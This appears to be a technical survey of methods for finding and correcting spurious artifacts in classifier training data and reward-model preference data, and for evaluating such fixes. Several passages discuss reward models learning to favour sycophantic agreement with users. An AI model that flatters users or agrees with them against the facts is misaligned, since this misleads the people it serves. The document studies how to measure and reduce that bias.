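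The score ranked a swapped pair above an unswapped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. The best of the other scores tested, the model's own confidence in the label, did so 62% and 59% of the time. Fifty validation pairs were enough to detect the biases accurately, but using pairs from a different dataset lowered the result for length from 80% to 62%. People could therefore contribute mainly by carefully choosing a few dozen comparisons from the same source as the training data.

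Min and colleagues also ranked the original HH data, without planting any errors, and had people reread the 100 pairs most suspected of length bias and 100 random ones:

| | Wrong label | Right label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious pairs | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random pairs | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The ranking is useful for deciding which pairs to reread. It is much less suitable for swapping labels automatically, since swapping all 100 suspicious pairs would have corrected 47 labels and made 38 correct labels wrong.

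In their retraining experiment, however, a program swapped the top-ranked pairs without anyone checking them. With 6.26% of the sycophancy data swapped, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on pairs where the less sycophantic answer should win, and fell from 74.0% to 68.0% on pairs where the more sycophantic one should win. Overall, the number of correct pairs rose from 206 to 225 out of 321. But the researchers had used 171 of those 321 pairs to choose the swaps, so the improvement is probably overstated.

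The length results are harder to interpret. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on pairs where the shorter answer should win, and fell from 44.9% to 38.1% on pairs where the longer one should. Average accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs, rose from 47% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. Training on the original labels also gave 49%. The swaps made the model choose the shorter answer more often, but these figures don't show that it got better at identifying the better answer.

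Correcting an annotator's habits could prevent such errors. Min and colleagues simulated an annotator who gave the wrong weight to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and adjusted the weights using influence on a simulated expert's labels. The annotator then agreed with the expert considerably more often. Real annotators may find it harder to change how they weigh these qualities.

### Describing what a dataset rewards

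Influence helps with a bias that someone already suspects, since they have to build a validation set for it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start without a suspicion. Their method describes in words what a set of comparisons rewards:

1. It converts both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one from the other.
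2. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few features. There are 32 features, and about four are active in any pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the method keeps it only if the results correlate with the feature.
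4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to votes from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots. They found that headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect in the dataset. When they read the comparisons involving refusals, they found that the refusals were often correct responses to harmful requests and that users overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

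They then used a program to swap the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models where guessing would score 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other parts, including mathematics and following instructions, did not clearly change. This is a large gain from one decision, but the model still judges safety poorly, picking the safe answer less than half the time.

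Of these methods, this one is closest to the loop of explanation, feedback and update, though its explanation describes the data rather than a trained model. Software discovered the feature, named it and selected the pairs, while people decided that the feature was harmful and how to correct it. A single judgement changed hundreds of labels because nobody had to approve each swap.

The judgement depends on the accuracy of the description it is based on. Three outside researchers rated as helpful 41 of the 47 features that predicted preferences. In one dataset, 60% of annotators' written reasons matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones. But *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a similar attempt on 7,008 stories in which the descriptions did not measure the features they were supposed to name. It therefore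 seems essential to read a range of pairs before changing any labels, as Movva and colleagues recommend.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) also extracts readable principles from comparisons, by prompting a language model. In a direct comparison, Movva and colleagues found that it missed the preference against refusals.

### Neutralising a feature

Developers could delete the stock opening from every answer, and the rest would make as much sense as before. They can't remove differences in length this way, because shortening the longer answer usually removes content and padding the shorter one makes it worse.

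Another option is to balance the data so that longer answers win only about half the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which balancing weakened the link between length and reward but also lowered overall accuracy, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. The paper also argues that correcting one bias can push training towards other biases still in the data, as happens when someone deletes a header word but leaves the author's name in.

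Liu and colleagues tried to neutralise many features at once without naming any of them. They combined each prompt's two answers with four written for two other prompts. They labelled an answer written for the prompt as better than one written for another prompt, and labelled two answers written for other prompts as a tie. This yields 14 new comparisons for each original one, eight with a winner and six ties, with no further human judgement.

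This adds 1,400 comparisons to the invented set of 100 pairs. On average, only the winner has the stock phrase in about 128 of the new comparisons, and only the loser has it in another 128. In a further 208, the answers tie and one has the phrase. Including the original pairs, the share won by the answer with the phrase falls from 100% to about 54%, and the extra reward falls to 0.16.

For the real data, they kept only new comparisons that the original reward model judged poorly, which brought the total to 2.4 million. The results for models based on Gemma-2-9b-it were:

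| | Original data | With mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average length of the trained language model's answers | 2,416 characters | 1,723 characters |
| Win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length | 33.5% | 52.5% |

RewardBench consists of pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The last two rows describe language models trained on answers that each reward model had ranked. The gains are substantial, and leaving out the ties made little difference. When Liu and colleagues planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in a tenth of the preferred answers, best-of-N selection with the new reward model also chose answers containing the phrase less often. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that mixing in answers from other prompts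 also worked in its experiments.

The method treats everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artifact. If the 40 preferred answers had been the only courteous ones, the calculation would be the same, and courtesy would lose most of its reward. The lower reasoning score may result from this, though Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code.

A later approach, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), also uses ties but adds fewer, choosing them by their estimated effect on the model's reliance on spurious features.

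Developers can also change the reward model instead of the comparisons. *HARVE* (2026) removes directions linked to known faults from the part of the network that produces the score, and reports better results than further training. This requires access to the network's internals, and the effects can vary between models. When *One Bias After Another* removed a direction associated with agreement, most of the models gave in to users less often on mathematics problems, but one gave in more often, rising from 76% to 89%.

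### Pairs that differ in one respect

For comparison data, the equivalent of a counterfactual revision is to make one answer better or worse in a single respect and pair it with the original. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, automated this with a method called Crome:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy or relevance.
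2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse. The better version becomes the preferred answer in a new pair.
3. The program attaches pairs of answers, old and new, to an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties.
4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on them together with the original data.

The third step deals with side effects of the rewriting. An answer that becomes more accurate may also become longer. With its own prompt, the longer version wins, but with an unrelated prompt the same two answers tie, so length alone can't explain the result. For a tie between answers whose rewards differ by Δ, training adds the penalty

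−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

which is lowest when Δ is zero.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with the mixed answers from *RRM*. One set of RewardBench results, for models based on Gemma-2-9B, was:

| | Overall | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| Mixed answers | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
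| Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome had the highest overall score in all six combinations of base model and training method, although mixed answers did better on difficult chat in three of them. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 sets of test items altered by, for example, paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Every version with ties did better than the one without them.

Mixed answers lowered the safety score and raised the reasoning score here, whereas Liu and colleagues found the opposite with a larger mixture of datasets. The side effects of a fix evidently depend on the data being corrected.

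Some of Crome's advantage may have come from Gemini's knowledge rather than from removing artifacts. Each rewritten pair trains the reward model on a stronger model's judgments of what is accurate or safe, which mixed answers can't provide. When Gemma-3-27B, a weaker model, did the rewriting, the overall score was 85.15%, which was still higher than the alternatives but by a smaller margin. No person judged an explanation or chose the qualities at any stage, so Crome can't correct Gemini's mistakes about what makes an answer good.

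Once someone has identified an artifact, developers can add it to the rejected answer in a comparison. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-4o minimally rewrites the rejected answer in a pair so that it shows a bias found in the reward model. A judge then checks that the preferred answer is still better and doesn't show the bias. After this check, between 528 and 811 pairs remained for each of the three reward models.

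Adding too many such pairs can create the opposite bias. In the invented set, copying 40 of the pairs that lack the stock phrase, and adding the phrase to the rejected answer in each copy, would balance the set exactly. Doing this for all 100 pairs would leave 40 pairs in which only the preferred answer has the phrase and 60 in which only the rejected answer does, so the model would learn to penalise a harmless opening.

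### When people really do prefer it

So far, "artifact" has meant something that a careful annotator would disregard. But many people who vote for responses with bulleted lists do like them, and would make the same choice after thinking it over. Calling their preference an artifact therefore means deciding what the model ought to value, which can't be determined from counts or influence scores.

The refusals on LMArena are an example, because the users who voted against them were probably not mistaken about what they wanted. Movva and colleagues describe these votes as misaligned and overrule them, which is easy to defend when the request is for help with a crime. Reasonable developers could disagree about a companion feature, a preference for sexual or intimate roleplay. The decision affects model rankings as well as training. Swapping the labels on refusals in LMArena's votes moved 16 of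 30 models by at least 50 points in the resulting ranking.

Reading the pairs sometimes shows that annotators had a different reason for a preference than it first appears. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 points, even though three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Most of the prompts were about other things, and people seem to have disliked the digression. Swapping these labels would reward digressions. It would be better to add comparisons in which sustainability is relevant, so that the model learns when to mention it.

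Tastes also differ between groups. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH. Annotators in Community Alignment prefer lists to paragraphs on average, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs. Correcting the data in either direction would impose one group's taste on the other. Movva and colleagues instead learned a separate weight for this formatting feature for each annotator, which slightly improved predictions of that person's choices. Choosing which features to personalise is also a value judgment. They suggest personalising formatting but not politics, where it could create echo chambers.

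Agreement with the user is the hardest case, because people may enjoy being agreed with but still not want to be misled. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that if annotators systematically favour agreement, a reward model that learns their preferences perfectly will favour it too, so collecting more of the same comparisons won't help. The bias comes from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, so those are the pairs to review. A reviewer can check which response is right if the question has a factual answer, but otherwise someone has to decide how much agreement is too much.

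In most of these methods, a researcher makes this decision, and it is easy to overlook. Min and colleagues make it when they choose the validation pairs, and Liu and colleagues make it when they set the rule that only qualities tied to the prompt count. In Crome, a language model makes it.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives more of the decision to the people whose preferences are being learned. They choose between two examples and also say which features they care about, which the system uses to create more comparisons. For instance, someone who picks a mushroom for its colour and shape probably doesn't care about its weight. Asking people which features matter might also work for length or flattery, but a user who says flattery doesn't matter may keep voting for flattering responses. The developer still has to decide whether to train on the statement or the votes.

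## Why a change to the data works with any model, and what that does not guarantee

Naive Bayes classifiers, image networks and reward models have little in common internally, yet researchers have tried to repair all of them by changing their training data. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni write that this approach is "applicable to any model regardless of the model complexity", because it alters nothing except the data. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

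1. Training is a procedure A that takes a dataset D and returns a model f, so f = A(D).
2. A correction C takes a dataset and returns another dataset, D′ = C(D). To apply it, developers don't need the parameters, gradients or architecture of f.
3. D′ has the same format as D, so the training procedure accepts it.
4. Developers can therefore compute A(C(D)) for any A, however complicated the resulting model is.

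The argument is sound, but it proves only that training will run and return some model. A program that ignores its training data and answers "atheism" for every post would also run on the corrected corpus, and the corrections would not improve its answers. Whether A(D′) relies less on the artifact than A(D) did depends on A, and the four steps do not address that.

The early evidence also came from a narrow range of models. Of the eleven studies in the survey that changed training data, eight used naive Bayes, logistic regression or a support vector machine, and only two used a pretrained language model.

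### What access each route needs

The data route does need access to something, namely the training data and the means to train again. The alternatives need different things:

| Route | What developers need | Train again? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the training data | The data and the training procedure | Yes |
| Edit the weights | Parameters that a person can read | No |
| Penalise gradients on marked features | A differentiable model, the data and control of the loss | Yes |
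| Switch off learned features | Access to the features inside the network | Yes |
| Put corrective rules on top of the model | Its predictions | No |

Editing weights is the fastest of these methods because the predictions change at once, but the size of the edit can be arbitrary. When users of one naive Bayes system said that a word supported a class, the program raised the word's weight for that class by 20% and lowered it by 20% for the other. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that this worked well, but that nobody knows whether 20% is the best choice.

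The gradient penalty, usually called "right for the right reasons", comes from work by Ross and colleagues in 2017. In the notation of Schramowski and colleagues, slightly simplified, training minimises

L = L_CLS + λ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

Here ŷₙₖ is the probability the model assigns to class k for example n. A_nd is 1 if a person marked part d of that example as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures how much the output would change if the marked part changed a little. Training must differentiate this derivative again with respect to the parameters, which rules out decision trees and any model the developer can only query. Ross and colleagues advise choosing λ so that the two terms are similar in size.

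With this access, the penalty can achieve more from the same feedback. For logistic regression with two classes, the derivative is w_d(1 − 2p), where w_d is the weight of the marked word and p is the predicted probability of atheism. The penalty is zero only if the weight is zero or the model is completely unsure (p = 0.5), and the ordinary loss discourages that uncertainty. Marking the header word in the 40 atheism posts of the example corpus therefore shrinks a weight that applies to every post. Adding altered copies of the same 40 posts instead still leaves the word only in atheism posts. A neural network has no single weight for the word, so the penalty acts only near the marked examples and its effect has to carry over to others.

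FIND, the main system for switching off learned features, shows them to people as word clouds. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, switching features off worked better on large faults, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on subtle ones, such as differences between reviews of different products.

Corrective rules need the least access to the model. Teso and colleagues describe a system in which users edit rules that approximate the model, for instance by removing a condition about gender from a rule for loan approvals. The program then adjusts its predictions for the affected cases without retraining. Results got worse when users wanted behaviour too far from what the model had learned. A related system, FROTE, generates training examples that follow the users' rules and trains the model on them. It coped with rules that differed considerably from the existing model.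 This is a point in favour of changing the data, since training on examples that follow a rule can change a model's behaviour more than adjusting its output can.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

Teso and Kersting tested how much the type of model matters with an experiment on small coloured images. Each image had 5 × 5 pixels in up to four colours, and two rules could explain its label:

- Rule 0: an image is positive if its four corner pixels have the same colour.
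- Rule 1: an image is positive if the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours.

The dataset contained only images for which both rules held or neither did, so correct labels alone could not show which rule was intended. The researchers treated each rule in turn as the right one, and a simulated user marked the pixels that LIME, which scores parts of an input, had wrongly identified as relevant.

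The program then made copies with a marked pixel recoloured in every way that kept the label correct. Suppose rule 0 is the intended one and the model has used a pixel in the top row. If that pixel is given its neighbour's colour in a copy of a positive image, rule 1 no longer holds, but the corners still match, so the copy stays positive. This copy is the first training example for which the two rules give different labels.

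Teso and Kersting trained two support vector machines on such copies. Both use 300 features of the form "pixel i has the same colour as pixel j", and both can represent either rule. They differ only in how training penalises large weights. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small weights. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of their absolute values, which favours a few large weights and sets the rest to zero.

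The copies had a strong effect on the L1 machine. Without them, it tended to learn rule 1, which involves fewer pixels. Copies made for rule 0 shifted it clearly towards rule 0, and copies made for rule 1 helped it learn that rule faster. The L2 machine had difficulty learning one rule without the other, and the copies had little effect on it. Teso and Kersting explain that it wasn't constrained enough, because it could still use both rules at once.

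### The learner decides how to fit the new examples

A small calculation shows how the same copy can have such different effects. Suppose an image is positive by both rules, with one feature for each rule, and call their weights w₁ (the intended rule) and w₂ (the other one). To classify the image with the required margin, the model needs

w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1

The copy reverses the second feature. Recolouring a pixel can also change whether it matches each of the 24 other pixels, so suppose that 24 incidental features go from 0 to 1. If their weights are v₁ to v₂₄, the copy adds the requirement

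w₁ − w₂ + v₁ + … + v₂₄ ≥ 1

The smallest weights that satisfy both requirements are:

| | Intended rule | Other rule | Each incidental feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, before the copy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| L2, after the copy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| L1, before the copy | any split that adds up to 1 | | 0 |
| L1, after the copy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The L2 model fits the copy almost entirely with the 24 incidental features. Their weights add up to 0.92, but the squares of those weights add up to less than 0.04, so using these features adds less to the L2 penalty than dropping the rule that the user rejected would. Under L1, the same weights would add the full 0.92 to the penalty, while dropping the rule adds nothing. Both models now classify the copy correctly, but only the L1 model has stopped using the rejected rule.

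The real experiment had many more images and copies, so these numbers are only an illustration. Still, the mechanism should apply widely. New examples supply the right answers, and a learner can often fit them while still using the artifact. A large network that memorises a few hundred copies would be in much the same position as the L2 machine.

The effect of a correction also depends on what else the model can learn from its input. Schramowski and colleagues trained two networks to recognise a fungal disease in discs cut from sugar beet leaves. One was trained on ordinary colour images and the other on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths, including some beyond the visible range. The discs lay on a nutrient gel, and the networks had learned to use the gel, which differed between diseased and healthy samples. A plant biologist decided that the background was always a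 wrong reason for a prediction, and the researchers penalised gradients there.

After the correction, the hyperspectral network began to use the leaf and even the disease spots. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) fell from 99% to 95% on the original kind of test image. When the researchers replaced the background of the test images with an average value taken from the background areas, the correction raised accuracy from 81% to 87%. With an average taken from whole images, it raised accuracy from 50% to 82%. The colour network kept using the background to some extent, whatever settings the researchers tried. In visible light, an infected leaf without spots can look just like a healthy one, so this network had little to use in place of the gel. The researchers used a penalty rather than altered copies, but altered copies would have the same problem, because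 no correction can supply information that the input lacks.

### Explanations can need more access than the fix

The argument for model independence covers only the last step of the loop. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that many methods for repairing a model assume that someone already knows about the shortcut. If an explanation is needed to find the shortcut, the loop requires as much access to the model as the explanation method does.

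LIME needs only predictions, so the loop can use it on a model that developers can query and retrain but not inspect. Explanations based on gradients require a differentiable model and, as Teso and colleagues note, make sense only for continuous inputs such as pixels. GradCAM, a popular kind of heat map, works only on convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time. Computing influence requires gradients and the Hessian or an approximation of it. The system described earlier that multiplied influential sentence pairs to repair BERT changed only the data, but it still needed access to the model's parameters.

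Someone with less access to a model may see a different fault, because fewer explanation methods are available to them. Friedrich and colleagues found that input gradients, GradCAM and LIME sometimes gave contradictory explanations of the same network. On handwritten digits with a planted patch, GradCAM's maps of the uncorrected network didn't highlight the patch in the examples they present, although the network's poor test accuracy showed that it relied on the patch.

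One way round the problem is to find the artifact with a small, open model and then train a large one on the corrected data. This seems reasonable for header words, which almost any text classifier would pick up. It is riskier for subtler artifacts, because the two models may rely on different ones.

### When retraining costs too much

Each round of feedback requires retraining the model. The crowd workers who deleted words from the newsgroup posts produced 310 classifiers in three rounds. Training that many is easy with support vector machines but infeasible with a large language model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that none of the fifteen studies they reviewed had considered the combined resources needed for explanation, feedback and retraining.

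The usual substitute is fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the existing model on the new data. The result is F(θ̂, D′) rather than A(D′), where θ̂ are the parameters that the model learned from the uncorrected data. How much of the old association remains depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts and which examples it includes.

Full retraining can be infeasible for large pretrained models, so Friedrich and colleagues tested correction on networks that had already trained on patches for 50 epochs. Altered copies repaired these networks, as an earlier section reported, and so did three of the five methods that change the loss. The other two failed. With the penalty on input gradients, accuracy dropped sharply before it recovered, so a developer who stopped early would have ended up with a worse model than before. The networks were small, and 50 epochs on one dataset is much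 less training than a language model's pretraining.

Fine-tuning only on the new examples can go wrong in a way that full retraining avoids. For example, one correction copies every post in the example corpus, adding the header word where it was absent and removing it where it was present. The originals and copies together are balanced, but the copies alone are not. The word appears in 60 of the copied atheism posts and all 100 of the copied Christianity posts, and the 40 copies without it are all about atheism. A model trained on these copies until it fitted them would learn to associate the word with Christianity instead of atheism. If it used only the word, it would score 30% on posts like the originals. Developers should therefore include originals in the fine-tuning data, even though the model has already seen them.

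### Associations from pretraining

A pretrained model starts with associations learned from uncorrected text. Even a perfectly balanced corrected dataset can leave these associations in place, and how well it counteracts them depends on the kind of correction.

Suppose a logistic regression model starts with a weight of 2 on the header word, so that the word alone gives an 88% probability of atheism. The slope of the training loss with respect to this weight is the sum of (p − y) over all posts that contain the word, where p is the predicted probability of atheism and y is 1 for atheism and 0 for Christianity. Two corrections then have different effects:

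- If developers delete the word from every post, the sum has no terms and the slope is zero. Apart from any general shrinking of weights, training leaves the inherited association as it was.
- If copies balance the word, so that it appears in 40 posts of each class, the slope is 40 × (0.88 − 1) + 40 × 0.88, or about 30. Training pushes the weight down until the word no longer affects the prediction.

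In a language model, words share parameters, so training on other text would also change the association somewhat, in a direction that is hard to predict. But the model probably still needs examples that contradict the association to unlearn it, and deletion doesn't provide any. The same probably applies to the reward models' inherited preference for longer answers, described in the previous section.

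### Changing the data or changing the loss

When Teso and Kersting introduced altered copies, they conceded that methods designed for a particular kind of model may work better in practice. They used copies because these work with every model and every type of explanation. The comparison by Friedrich and colleagues shows how much performance is lost in exchange for this generality. They compared copies with five methods that change the loss, giving each method complete and correct feedback from a program. The table gives the results for pictures of clothing with a planted patch. Its last two columns show how much of the patch the explanations still highlighted after correction. The first of these columns uses input gradients, and the second uses LIME, which none of the five loss methods used in training.

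| Method | Test accuracy | Patch highlighted, input gradients | Patch highlighted, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.3% | 25.0% | 57.6% |
| Altered copies | 87.7% | 8.1% | 31.1% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 89.4% | 0.0% | 27.4% |
| Penalty on influence | 87.6% | 6.0% | 34.9% |
| Penalty on GradCAM | 78.6% | 2.1% | 38.1% |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 76.7% | 15.9% | 40.2% |
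| Reward for using the right region | 58.2% | 29.4% | 51.4% |

Contextual decomposition calculates how much one region of an image contributes to the prediction. Copies come second in accuracy, less than two points behind the best penalty and well ahead of three of the loss methods. The penalty on input gradients looks perfect by its own measure, but the network is trained to minimise that measure. By LIME's measure, its lead over copies is small. On the handwritten digits, all six methods scored between 96.6% and 99.1%, so the choice of method made little difference there.

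Two of the loss methods also reacted strangely to bad feedback. When the program marked arbitrary areas of the clothing pictures, accuracy fell by 37.3 points with the penalty on influence, apparently because training collapsed, and rose by 12.2 points with the penalty on contextual decomposition. Friedrich and colleagues consider that gain a warning sign, since a method that improves a model whatever the user marks isn't really using the feedback.

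Copies did less well on photographs of skin lesions. No method raised accuracy on these, but some penalties greatly reduced the network's attention to the coloured patches beside the lesions. LIME's explanations highlighted 63.6% of the patch without correction, 61.5% with copies and 34.7% with the penalty on GradCAM. The penalty on input gradients, which was the best method for clothing, only reduced the share to 58.9%. A developer with access to gradients therefore still has to find out which penalty suits the data.

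Adding copies as counterexamples is a good choice when feedback is plentiful and the artifact occurs in every class, and it is often the only choice when the model isn't differentiable. When feedback is scarce or incomplete, a gradient penalty is probably the better choice if it can be used. Both conclusions rest mainly on small image networks from 2022 and on simulated users.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) trained models on three datasets with strong spurious correlations and tested them on clean data. Its own training method did better than both a gradient penalty and training without explanations at every dataset size, but the comparison did not include altered copies.

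*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) generates changed versions of images, and a "teacher" decides which to add to the training data. In most of its experiments the teacher is a second network trained on data without the artifact. In some it is a person, who sees the original and the changed image side by side and keeps or discards the new one. Another teacher keeps or discards images at random. This is a valuable control because extra images can improve a model even if the feedback is worthless, and a comparison with an uncorrected model can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the extra images.

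### Using the corrected data for another model

Developers replace models often, so it matters whether a dataset corrected with the help of one model also improves the next. Corrected labels should carry over best, since a wrong label is wrong for every model. A word's balance across classes also carries over, because it is a property of the dataset. If the header word appears in 40 posts of each class, no model can use the word alone to predict the class.

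Corrections chosen to fix one model's mistakes transfer less well to other models. Teso and Kersting suggest saving effort by making only the copies that would influence the current model. Some of the reward-model methods described earlier keep only the new pairs that an existing reward model judges badly. Selecting this way leaves out examples that the first model already handled but a second model might need. In the colours experiment, copies made for a model that used the top row would teach nothing new to a model that already used the corners.

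Even corrections that were not tailored to a model can help one model and not another. The crowd workers' revisions of film reviews nearly always helped, whichever of five kinds of classifier was trained on them. The same project's revised sentence pairs, however, made little difference to BERT, and RoBERTa did better with ordinary data.

It makes sense to keep the feedback itself, such as the words people marked and the posts in which they marked them, along with the data it produced. Developers can then make new copies for the next model, or use the same marks in a gradient penalty if that model allows one.

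## How to tell whether a fix has worked

Most developers look first at held-out accuracy, but it can fall after a good fix because held-out examples still contain the artifact. In the example corpus, deleting the header word lowered accuracy from 70% to 60%, because the model then relied on vocabulary that predicts the correct label 60% of the time. Deleting a useful word would also lower accuracy, so developers need other measures. The table applies several of them to four simple models of the corpus. The third model is overcorrected, which can happen when developers fine-tune only on copies with the header word switched.

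| What the model uses | Held-out accuracy | Header word absent or random | Header word reversed | Both texts of a contrast pair right | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header word as a sign of atheism | 70% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Vocabulary | 60% | 60% | 60% | 36% | 60% |
| Header word as a sign of Christianity | 30% | 50% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| A coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

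The overcorrected model relies on the header word as much as the original did, but it ranks first on a test with the artifact reversed. Anyone who uses a reversed test therefore also needs a test in which the word is absent or appears at random.

### Tests from another source

An outside test, such as the web pages about religion, uses texts that nobody altered for the experiment, so it resembles the data a model will process in use. But a new source differs from the training data in many ways and may even contain the same artifact.

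A test on one outside dataset is also weak evidence. *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that lets users mark words in a text classifier's explanations and then penalises the model for relying on them. In one experiment, the program penalised a hate-speech classifier for relying on the names of groups, such as "muslims". Accuracy rose from 88.2% to 90.1% on one outside dataset, fell from 64.5% to 62.3% on a second and rose from 67.2% to 67.9% on a third. With a different form of the penalty, accuracy also rose on the first dataset but fell on the other two, by 5.2 and 2.3 points, so testing on the first alone would have suggested that both versions worked.

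A fix can also lower performance on the original data by more than it raises performance on outside data. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a hate-speech model whose performance on an outside set of tweets rose by 0.47% while its accuracy on the original data fell by 0.8%. With another setting, performance rose by 1.32% on outside data and fell by 3.64% on the original data. Such a fix makes sense only if the model will mostly be used on texts unlike its training data.

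### Planted artifacts

Researchers who plant an artifact, such as the patches in the corners of clothing pictures, know exactly where it is, so they can randomise it at test time without changing anything else. They can also train a reference model on clean data to see how much accuracy a perfect fix would recover.

However, a planted artifact is usually the only one anyone has to deal with. When Friedrich and colleagues corrected a network that relied on coloured patches beside skin lesions, the new explanations highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which nobody had planted or suspected. A score for attention to the patches would have improved whether or not the network used the corners. Planted artifacts are therefore good for comparing ways of removing a known fault, but they don't test whether people would have found it.

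### Contrast sets

A contrast set is a group of slightly edited versions of one test example, usually with a different correct label. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) propose that a dataset's creators write these edits themselves. In a task about the order of events, for instance, changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reverses the answer. The edits resemble counterfactual revisions, but they are meant for testing a model, not training it.

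The strictest score is contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every text right:

consistency = share of sets C(x) for which f(x′) = y′ for all (x′, y′) in C(x)

Here f is the model, x is the original test example, x′ is a text in the set, and y′ is the correct label for x′. In the table above, each set consists of a post and a revision that defends the other view and keeps the header. A model that uses only the header word gives both texts the same answer, so one answer is right. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss, but its consistency is zero, while a coin toss gets both texts right a quarter of the time. The 36% for the vocabulary model holds if its errors on the two texts are independent.

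Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten language datasets, and report that one person can produce 1,000 good examples in about a week. The leading models of 2020 scored up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests.

A high score on a contrast set is less informative than a low one, because nobody can write every possible edit. High scores are especially doubtful if the training data contain the same kinds of edit as the test. Joshi and He added revisions with changed negations to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose from 62.6% to 72.9% on test examples with changed negations, but fell from 65.8% to 63.2% on those with replaced words and from 69.0% to 66.7% on those with replaced phrases. For the same reason, Gardner's team provided no matching contrast sets for training. They also advise against showing a model's answers to the people who write the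 edits, since this would bias the test towards that model's quirks.

### Accuracy on the worst-served group

Average accuracy can hide a group of examples on which the model nearly always fails. The commonest remedy, according to *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, is worst-group accuracy. Testers divide the examples by label y and artifact a, and take the lowest result:

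worst-group accuracy = min over all groups (y, a) of the accuracy on that group

The example corpus has four such groups, but one is empty. It contains no Christianity posts with the header word, so a tester would have to find or write some.

Measuring worst-group accuracy can reverse the conclusion about whether a fix worked. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) studies image models that first score concepts a person can name, such as "beach" or "hooked beak", and then classify the image from those scores. A reviewer removes the irrelevant concepts. The paper's method, CBDebug, then gives more weight to training images in which a removed concept appears with an unusual label, and mixes pictures of the concept into other images without changing their labels. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, average accuracy fell from 76.2%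 to 68.7%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%.

A model can still be poor after its worst-group score improves. In the table, a coin toss scores 50%, while the original header-word model scores zero. On Waterbirds, a dataset for classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds against varying backgrounds, CBDebug raised one model's worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 51.9%. That is a large improvement, but with two classes it is hardly better than guessing for the worst group.

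Small groups make the measure noisy as well. If each of four groups has 40 test posts and the model's true accuracy is 60% in every group, chance typically moves each score by about 8 points, and the lowest of the four will average about 52%. Testers also need to know the artifact in advance to form the groups.

Different benchmarks can disagree about which repair is best. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method on Waterbirds in earlier published results was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They propose three requirements for a benchmark:

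- Ordinary training does clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Different repair methods get different scores.
- Benchmarks of similar difficulty rank the methods similarly.

By difficulty they mean how much the spurious correlation gets in the way. They measure it with

K = log [ P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | ordinary model) ]

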